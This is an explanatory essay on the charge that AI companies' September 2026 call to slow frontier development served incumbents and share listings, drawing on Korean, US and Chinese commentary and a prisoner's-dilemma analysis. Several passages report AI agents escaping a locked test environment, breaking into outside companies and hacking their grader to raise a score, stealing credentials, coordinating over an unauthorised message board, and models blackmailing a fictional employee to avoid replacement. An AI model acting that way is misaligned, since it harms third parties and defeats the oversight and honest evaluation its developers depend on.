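# The charge that AI companies' 2026 slowdown call served incumbents and share listings

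## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their most capable models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind had publicly backed it. All four lead frontier companies, which build AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Critics in South Korea, the United States and China responded that the call served the interests of those making it. They argued that strict safety standards would make it more expensive for latecomers such as start-ups, Korean developers and Chinese labs to catch up, and that less uncertainty about safety would protect investors in companies about to sell shares.

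Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules serve the firms instead. An incumbent advantage is a benefit that a rule or event gives to the firms already leading a market but not to newcomers. For example, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for an expensive safety test, while a start-up may be unable to. A rule can favour incumbents without any capture if legislators wrote it for good reasons and its cost happens to fall hardest on small firms, so evidence that incumbents benefit does not by itself establish their motive.

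An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. A company's statements about safety can affect its share price because what buyers will pay depends partly on the risks they see. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing listings in 2026, though OpenAI postponed its listing on the day the essay appeared.

### The months before

In June Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next, more capable AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from struggling to write a single coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The worry is that progress will compound as each better model speeds up the building of its successor, and that the people who have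 to test and understand these systems may not keep up.

Anthropic also gave a reason for not slowing down alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports the company's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing. If this argument is right, a company that sincerely wants to slow down has to ask its rivals to slow down too, and from outside that request looks the same as one meant to hold them back.

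On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act on computers over many steps without a person directing each one, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to harden itself. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly round-up from early September, describes an earlier "Wiki Incident" that OpenAI had decided not to reveal.

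On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories urged the US government to support international work on technical and oversight tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including senior executives. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

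The letter was narrower than the September call. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) summarised it as a request for the means to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". Signing it did not commit anyone to slowing down. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company in equally conditional terms. Its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

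By early September that point was much closer. Pachocki warned that capabilities were developing rapidly, that alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) was not keeping up, and that the ability to monitor models was eroding fast. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. An Anthropic employee resigned and posted a statement accusing the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, treats the resignation and statement as the immediate background to the essay.

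The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were pressing the House Speaker to keep the chamber in session and act. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That motive would also be self-interested, but it differs from holding back latecomers or reassuring shareholders.

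### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He writes that recursive self-improvement, if left unchecked, could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. He grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that the same misalignment in a more capable swarm could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet,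 a network of hijacked computers. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he does not treat the episode as OpenAI's problem alone.

Calls to slow AI date back to at least 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant failures. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

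The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. The teams would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators let outsiders verify a promise to slow down, which nobody could otherwise do, though their presence does not itself slow development. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally, and at the same time called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

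Under democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Anthropic could not do this alone. Amodei notes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

Global coordination would be a job for governments, including China's. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible agreement. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War missile caps, which limited the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent. Slowing from extremely fast to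 somewhat fast, he argues, would likewise give up little strategic advantage.

Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point the projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He presumably meant this to reassure American readers, but it is close to what the critics allege, that the leaders would slow down and still lead. He notes in the essay that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had already drawn charges of "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

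Much of the later argument failed to distinguish between pacing, a pause and a halt. Under pacing, in Amodei's sense, training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A pause stops the work temporarily. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in, and the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter wanted a pause across the industry. A halt stops the work indefinitely, and the Sanders–Casar ban comes closest to that. No executive who backed the essay on 12 September asked for a halt or an industry-wide pause.

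### What the other executives agreed to

Altman went furthest in a post at 12:30, which *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The two companies thus made matching commitments on the only step that needed no one else's permission.

Altman's emphasis differed on the rest of the plan. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from antitrust law, before addressing safety. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that he took pacing to mean progress that was still rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs.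 On that reading, the slowdown is largely a by-product of doing safety work properly, which is a weaker idea than an agreed speed limit. OpenAI's policy staff had gone further a few days before the essay, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop".

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI arm SpaceXAI, quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and added, "Dario is right." He made no commitment on evaluators or anything else. Berkowitz found the endorsement startling because Musk had, in Berkowitz's account, stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. As Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right*, this overlooks the 2023 letter, which Musk signed.

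Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, did not comment until seven in the evening. He wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but that "the details need working through". Those details included everything that would bind Google, and he did not promise in the post to admit evaluators.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI model development at Microsoft, joined in two days later. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that "now's the time" for the top labs to coordinate on safety, by which he meant disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Such disclosure overlaps with the evaluators' work but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Suleyman also did not accept Anthropic as a guide to safety. Constantin (2026) reported, in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, that within days he was arguing that the way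 Anthropic trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* describes his disagreement as subtle, while the Associated Press reports that he pushed back.

Those who responded widely agreed that development should be slower but agreed very little on how to slow it. Berkowitz wrote the next morning that it remained to be seen whether the executives meant the same thing by "slow". David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, had already argued late on Saturday night that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not start pacing voluntarily, without waiting for the government, the public would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

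### From the White House to a second essay

President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. According to Grech, he said in Ireland that pacing would hand China an advantage, and he blamed the fears behind it on "negative forces". On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. On 17 September Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. The Associated Press had, however, quoted Altman a day earlier as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though it did not report when he said this.

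Although the White House rejected the call, Trump gathered the industry's leaders on 29 September, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman attended. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and adds that the administration was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

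Accounts differ on how much of the September plan survived in the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves", which is nearly the opposite of a slowdown under outside supervision. Amodei (2026), in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was more favorable and credited the Accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The two accounts are compatible, because the Accord addressed the checking of companies' safety practices but, according to Basu, did not limit the speed of development.

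By the time of the November essay, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Washington and Beijing had also taken a small first step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote. He stated his international aim more pointedly than before, writing that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on what China can buy. The essay sketches principles for legislation on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei repeats that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

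## How Korean commentators read the call

South Korean news outlets first reported the call as a warning about AI. On 13 September, *통제 이탈·자기개선까지* (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026), an explainer in the technology daily Electronic Times, attributed the executives' change of course to a growing threat. Early worries about generative AI were false answers, bias and deepfakes. Agents take real actions, Jung wrote, and people may lose the ability to understand and control models that improve themselves. The same day, *AI 수장들도 "개발 늦춰야"* (Kim Yeon-sook and Kim Kyung-yoon, 2026) reported the executives' agreement for the news agency Yonhap. Under the headline, it also reported that OpenAI, which had filed for a listing in June, had given up on listing that year.

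By the following afternoon, reporters were asking why these companies had made the call, and why now. Lee Yun-gu (2026) took up the question in *왜 하필 지금?* ("Why now, of all times?"), an article for the business site Newsway. Lee first gave the executives' reason, that safeguards and means of control should come before further gains in performance. Lee then raised the suspicion that the leading companies were protecting what they already had, since slowing down together may make it easier for them to keep their technical lead and market position.

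This version of the charge does not depend on a new law or a share sale, but it is incomplete, because the leaders keep their lead over latecomers only if something slows the latecomers too. If four leaders slow down together, they keep their places relative to one another, but a fifth company that keeps its old pace gains on all of them.

### The companies' accounts

A fuller version appeared on the morning of 15 September. Kwon Young-jeon (2026), in *앞에선 AI속도조절 한목소리*, written from San Francisco for Yonhap, contrasted the executives' public agreement with their private calculations about IPOs and leadership of the industry. About four hours later, Jeong Seung-pil (2026) gave a shorter account in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, on the news site iNews24. Both reporters relied on a Wall Street Journal analysis of 14 September and quoted David Sacks's demand that the companies stop presenting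 their motives as altruistic. Because the two articles share American sources and make nearly the same argument, together they are not much stronger evidence than one alone.

The passages Kwon quotes from the Journal are milder than the charge. They describe an industry brought to a crisis by a conflict between money and safety, which involves scientific progress, moral duty and economic incentives. Executives could face that conflict whether or not they sincerely feared the technology. Kwon's next sentence goes much further, summarizing the criticism as a claim that the companies champion safety to raise their valuations before listing and to hold rivals in check.

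Frontier companies spend enormous sums on computing power to train a model before it earns anything. If they all stopped development at the same time, Kwon writes, they would save that money while the models already on sale kept bringing in revenue. Operating profit would improve, and Anthropic and OpenAI could then show more attractive figures in the financial statements they must disclose before a listing. Kwon calls the training costs astronomical but gives no figure, and attributes the general idea that the companies would benefit to analysis "in the market" without naming an analyst.

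Amodei had called for pacing, not a stop, so the saving would be smaller than Kwon implies. Jeong Seung-pil came closer to the proposal when he said that companies can cut their training costs if competition in development eases. But he left out the cost of the extra safety work, which Altman had acknowledged.

The argument also depends on customers staying. Jeong ends the article with DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese companies that are quickly catching up with the Americans, and treats them as a limit on how far a slowdown can go. If they kept releasing better models while the American companies held back, they could take some of the revenue those companies are expected to keep. A slowdown is therefore more likely to improve the American companies' accounts if they keep their lead.

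Kwon finds it striking that Anthropic and OpenAI had opposite listing plans and that each interpreted AI safety to suit its own. Anthropic, which had called for slower development first, reportedly still planned to list by the end of the year, while OpenAI cited safety as its reason for waiting until the following year. But if listing on schedule and postponing both count as signs of self-interest, the listing decisions cannot show whether the charge is true. Jeong's evidence, again from an American newspaper, is more useful. The New York Times reported in June, before the argument for pacing had become prominent, that OpenAI was considering a delay because of its valuation. This gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's stated explanation for the delay, but it is much weaker evidence about why Altman endorsed Amodei's essay.

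The claim about investors reached Korean readers later, also from the United States. On 28 September, HuffPost Korea published Yoo Ja-in's (2026) *오픈AI·앤트로픽 'AI 신중론'은 결국 자사 이기주의일까*, which relays an Associated Press report from the day before. In that report, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, reads the companies' caution as a way to win over investors ahead of the share listings and the midterm elections. Yoo explains this as an effort to make investors see the firms as safe. Rolfes is interpreting the companies' strategy, and Yoo's article gives no evidence that investors responded that way.

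Yoo also reports a complaint separate from those about latecomers and share prices. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction benefits the companies by drawing attention away from existing harms. Shoker's examples are the environmental effects of data centres, uncontrolled hacking, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war. The complaint fits some of what the executives said, but Amodei's essay relies largely on a hacking incident that had already happened.

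Most of these articles are news reports, and the reporters seldom make the accusation in their own name. Lee Yun-gu writes that suspicion "is also emerging". Kwon and Jeong both open with an emerging "analysis", but neither says in that sentence whose analysis it is, so a reader cannot tell whether the view belongs to an investor, a rival company or the reporter. Lee Byung-chul's *세계 최강 AI 기업이 주장하는 AI 감속론, 진정성 의문* (Financial News, 20 September 2026) is more direct. The headline calls the sincerity of the companies' case for slowing down doubtful, and the report begins by noting that until recently they were competing to build bigger and more powerful AI first. That reversal is a fair reason to ask questions, but it could also follow from new evidence, which is how Amodei explains his own change of mind.

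### Open models and the distance to China

In *①감속론의 속내...규제 앞세운 개방형 옥죄기인가*, published minutes after the Newsway article, Lee Hong-gyu (2026) of the news agency Newspim focuses more on the regulation that came with the proposal. Lee observes that three rival chief executives had never before agreed in public, on the same day, to slow the improvement of their best models. According to Lee, the industry's attention went to the condition Amodei attached, a demand for government regulation that he presented in one package with voluntary restraint.

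The headline asks whether the real aim is to squeeze open models. These are mostly open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Some safety rules would be harder for these developers to meet, for reasons unrelated to favouritism. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it after an accident. A developer can do neither once it has published the parameters, so a law that required continuous monitoring could rule out open publication without mentioning it. Kwon says in the Yonhap article that rules shaped by the makers of closed models could also keep out start-ups, or stop open models and Chinese companies from catching up.

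Lee's description of the package is only partly accurate, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for a law.

Newspim had been pursuing this line before Amodei published anything about pacing. In August it ran a four-part series on a "war" between the open and closed camps of AI. In the headline of the third part, published on 19 August, it asked whether warnings about the danger of open models were a way of kicking away the ladder dressed up as national security. The fourth part, published two days later, was about what would happen to Anthropic's and OpenAI's IPO plans if open models erased their advantage. Both halves of the September charge were therefore circulating in Korea more than three weeks before the essay appeared. The suspicion did not start as a response to the call, but Newspim's readers also had an explanation for Amodei's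 proposal before they read it.

The division into camps explains some of the reactions. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta, which the August series described as betting on open models, opposed or doubted a coordinated slowdown. Kwon, however, lists Meta among the makers of closed models who are leading the push for rules. Nvidia also sells the chips that AI developers train on, so slower development could reduce its sales. Commercial interest predicts the opponents' positions about as well as the supporters', so it is not evidence of which side has described the danger correctly.

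*②중국과 남은 격차 6개월뿐* (2026), the second part of Lee's September series, appeared two days later. Its headline puts the remaining American lead over China at only six months and presents the slowdown as what the companies produced instead of a race. If that figure is right, it is a problem for both Amodei's plan and the charge against it. A slowdown no longer than the American lead would be much shorter than the extra year or two he wanted for alignment work, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

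*이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"*, a report by Oh Dong-hyun and Yun Jeong-min (2026) for the news agency Newsis, contrasts the same two worries in its headline, that humanity will go extinct if things go on as they are and that China might not slow down. The worry about China is nearly the opposite of the one in Newsway. Lee Yun-gu expected a joint slowdown to protect the leaders' advantage, whereas the worry about China supposes that a slowdown would give that advantage away. They could both be right if American law binds American start-ups but not Chinese labs, because the leaders would then be safer from challengers at home but more exposed to those abroad.

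### Korea's place on the ladder

In these arguments, the latecomer is usually an American start-up or a Chinese lab. Jeong Seung-pil's article mentions DeepSeek, Alibaba, and start-ups short of money and staff, but no Korean developer. The trade publication AIPost brought Korea into the discussion, and its fullest treatment came from the head of a small Korean company.

Yoo Hyung-dong (2026), in *AI 브레이크, 누가 밟을 수 있나?* ("Who can press the AI brake?"), reports the views of Jeong Woo-ju, chief executive of inDJ, which makes Noonchee AI, software meant to recognise a user's emotions and situation. Jeong accepts the charge that the leaders may be "kicking away the ladder", or removing the means by which others could follow them to the top. Jeong argues that a large company can repeatedly bear the cost of having its models checked as an operating expense, while for a new company the same check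 is a harsh initial cost that it may have to pay before it has anything to sell.

Jeong also compares the dispute over AI safety to Britain in 1789, when the law barred textile technicians from emigrating and machine drawings from leaving the country. He thinks that in both cases the leader's rules for protecting its technology keep latecomers down. The comparison best fits one of the Anthropic proposals Yoo lists, limits on the supply of chipmaking equipment, because those limits are also intended to keep a technology from competitors. Having evaluators inspect Anthropic's own offices does not keep technology from anyone. Such inspections could still raise costs for newcomers if governments required them of every developer, but that would be a side effect, and lawmakers could reduce it by exempting small developers.

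Jeong does not treat the warning as a pretext. He cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into some 1,200 agents that should have remained isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them went beyond their assigned work and took part in an attack on outside systems. Jeong considers this a concrete example of the danger. But he argues that a failure to keep agents apart does not by itself justify slowing all development or restricting chip supplies, and that anyone who proposes such a rule has to explain how it would reduce that particular risk.

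Jeong therefore warns against two mistakes: accepting the companies' rules because the danger has turned out to be real, and denying the danger because the companies stand to gain. This is the most careful statement of the problem in the Korean coverage, though Jeong, as the head of a start-up, has reason to prefer light rules. That interest is probably indirect. His company makes emotion-recognition software and would be unlikely to fall under standards written for the most capable models, unless those standards reached much further down the industry than Amodei suggested.

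Jeong concludes that Korea, which says it wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, needs to do more than build good models. It also needs to be able to measure the risks of its own models and prove them safe, judge whether the tests proposed by the big American companies are sound, and challenge unreasonable barriers with evidence. Jeong wants Korea to help write the standards as well as comply with them. He says developers' knowledge is essential to that work but does not entitle them to decide how much risk society should accept or on what terms other firms may enter the market.

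None of this explains exactly how an American standard would raise a Korean company's costs. It could if the company wanted to sell in the United States, if Korea copied the rule, or if governments adopted the same tests through the kind of global body that Amodei imagines. A purely voluntary agreement among American companies would affect Korean developers much less. Jeong's emphasis on judging other people's tests makes most sense if he expects those tests to become the international norm.

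### Columnists who believed the warning

Reporter Ma Ju-young's column *AI 수장들의 자발적 '스톱'* (2026) appeared in AIPost just after midnight on 14 September, before most of the sceptical articles. Ma already called it a fatal misjudgement to read the call as ordinary industry politics. Ma wrote that the executives had stopped because they had seen their creations begin to escape control, and compared their alarm to that of zookeepers who had watched the monster from closest up.

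Ma draws the opposite lesson for Korea from the one the ladder image suggests. Ma sees a danger that a latecomer will copy the race just as the leaders have begun to regret it. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since early 2026, has "trust" in its full name, but Ma finds that it mostly provides for deregulation, industrial promotion and government support. While the leading countries discuss independent evaluation, Korea is still discussing how to loosen its rules and grow. Ma wants the government and the National Assembly to fill the gaps in the Act at once.

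The column is weaker on the facts. Ma writes that Anthropic's Mythos model ignored human instructions and conspired with other AIs to build an attack system, but in Amodei's account the serious incident involved OpenAI's agents. Ma also takes the companies' fear as evidence of the danger, an inference the sceptics refuse to make.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University's graduate school for the management of technology, relies more on particular events. In the Electronic Times column *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), on the need for pacing and its feasibility, Lee traces the alarm to cases in which agents acted outside human control. In one case in May, before the July break-in, agents in an OpenAI security test stole Hugging Face users' login credentials, entered their accounts and searched outside systems for weaknesses. Lee also cites controlled experiments that Anthropic published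 in June 2025, in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional employee or leaked sensitive information to avoid being replaced.

The second part of Lee's argument is about how capable AI has become. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 99.9% at its best setting on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and can plan and carry out long tasks using the web and ordinary software. Lee describes it as, in effect, the beginning of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most intellectual work. These incidents and results give people outside the companies a reason to want slower development whatever Amodei's motives were, but they do not show that his specific proposals are fair to latecomers.

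### Four claims to test

The Korean articles often run the benefits together, as if a company that gained in one way must gain in all of them. The benefits depend on different things. A cost barrier needs binding rules, better accounts need an actual cut in spending, and a reassuring public statement needs neither. Taken apart, the charge comes to four claims:

1. Strict safety standards would cost latecomers more, relative to their means, than they would cost the frontier companies. Jeong Woo-ju makes this case most clearly. Much depends on the coverage threshold, the level of computing power or revenue above which a developer falls under a rule. A high threshold would spare most start-ups but could still burden a well-funded challenger that had just crossed it.
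2. Slowing down together would preserve the leaders' advantage. This is Lee Yun-gu's suspicion, and it holds only if latecomers slow down at least as much as the leaders do. That could happen because the rules bind them, or because they have been learning from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from. If Chinese or open-weight developers closed the gap during a slowdown, the claim would be wrong.
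3. Slower development would improve the companies' accounts before they sold shares. Kwon and Jeong Seung-pil both argue this. Training costs would have to fall by more than the added cost of safety work and any lost sales, and early enough for the saving to appear in the prospectus, the document with its accounts and risks that a company must publish before a listing.
4. The call would make investors less worried about safety, and so more willing to buy. Rolfes's interpretation points this way. It could work even if no company slowed down at all, but it could also backfire, because an executive who says that AI might escape human control is telling prospective shareholders about a risk they may not have considered.

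## The same suspicion in the United States and China

The Korean reporters took much of their case from American sources, and in the United States the charge was almost a year old when Amodei's September essay appeared. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, answered a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, by writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his complaint that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic did not file for a listing until more than seven months later, so the accusation of regulatory capture is older than the one about investors.

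Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, replied within days in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). He judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking", and called Sacks's line convenient for the White House and for some of Anthropic's rivals. This is a reporter's impression of two people, and even if it is right, a company can believe in a danger and still gain from the rules it proposes.

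When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

### Sacks's argument

Sacks wanted developers to be free to build without asking permission. He repeated this in July, when the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public ranking and cost roughly 40% less. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

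In August, the investor Gavin Baker claimed on the podcast Sacks co-hosts to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote on X that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions for firms with low revenue or low training costs. Sacks answered that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He wrote that models would have to wait for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints.

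Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, thinks the DMV comparison helps the case for regulation, since most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although a sandwich shop there faces more federal regulation than an AI company does. Kahn concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier. The restaurant example shows that regulated markets can stay competitive, but it is weak evidence of how many frontier AI companies would survive regulation, because a restaurant costs far less to start.

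In his reply to the September essay, Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI do not need Washington to stop a model they fear. They are the frontier, so if both decline to build it, it does not arrive. The easiest way to avoid superintelligence, he told them, was "for you to agree not to build it". On this argument, whatever they ask Washington for must serve some other purpose. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had two requests in mind: relief from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would take precedence over product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named as an example.

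Sacks had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Leading Republicans took a similar line that weekend. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) sets Sacks's advice to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" beside remarks by Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, who said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Kevin Hassett, a White House official, said the administration would like the private sector to run any slowdown. But Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, wanted the federal government to play a much bigger role. The conservative site Townhall ran an article on Sacks's argument titled *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

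Sacks's argument rests on a fear he did not share. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His advice to stop building challenged the companies' sincerity, and he would probably have disliked the result if they had followed it. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, and Sacks again called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

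The conservative press was also suspicious. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in National Review, described Amodei as once again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner before the September essay, had already argued that Amodei's rules would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

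Geoffrey Douglas's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), in The Patriot Post, adds an argument that does not depend on motive. Douglas points out that regulators could stop a company from developing a model, or from using one internally, because it had missed a safety standard, even if they had not shown any imminent danger. He asks how an agency could set that standard when Amodei himself says that smarter models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside them. An AI agency would lack the decades of crashes and drug reactions that regulators of aircraft and medicines can learn from.

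This is a serious objection to any detailed approval regime. It is a weaker argument for leaving the decision to developers, because Amodei's admission applies to them too. If nobody can yet tell whether a model is safe, the companies' own assurances are also less reliable.

### Whether rivals can simply agree to stop

Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow its own work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. In a 16 September article, Associated Press reporters also accept that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. They blame the lack of a slowdown on competition, the race to sell shares, and a White House anxious about China.

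Game theorists call the difficulty a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives one company's illustrative score for each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows down, a company scores 4 by racing, because it takes the lead, and 3 by slowing down too. If the rival races, the company scores 1 by racing, because it keeps up, and 0 by slowing down. Racing scores higher in both cases, so both companies race and score 1, though each would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. A promise to slow down does not change the scores, so each company still gains by breaking it. A penalty that both expect to face for racing lowers the score for racing, and a sincere company could want to be subject to it so that its rival is too.

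Sacks reasoned the same way in August when he opposed American safety rules, arguing that China would not adopt them. This is also a company's objection to slowing down while its rivals carry on, but Sacks accepted the problem for countries and not for companies.

He could reply that the table misdescribes the companies. It gives racing alone the highest score, a 4, but an executive who expects a catastrophe can hardly think that outcome is best, since the catastrophe would hit the racer too. If the 4 were a 2, a company that expected its rival to slow down would do best by also slowing down, and the agreement would hold without a penalty. Each company would still need evidence that the other was slowing down, because a company that expected its rival to race would do better by racing. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit could provide that evidence.

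I think this reply does real damage to the claim that the companies could do nothing without government.

But it depends on every executive rating the danger as highly as Amodei does. An executive who thought their own company would handle dangerous models most safely might still prefer to win the race.

Sacks could also point out that the companies deal with each other repeatedly. Each could threaten to race permanently if the other breaks the agreement. With the scores in the table, each company then does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If the score for racing alone rises from 4 to 10, it must value the next round at least seven-ninths as much. Recursive self-improvement could raise that score a great deal, and a company that got far enough ahead might have no reason to fear retaliation.

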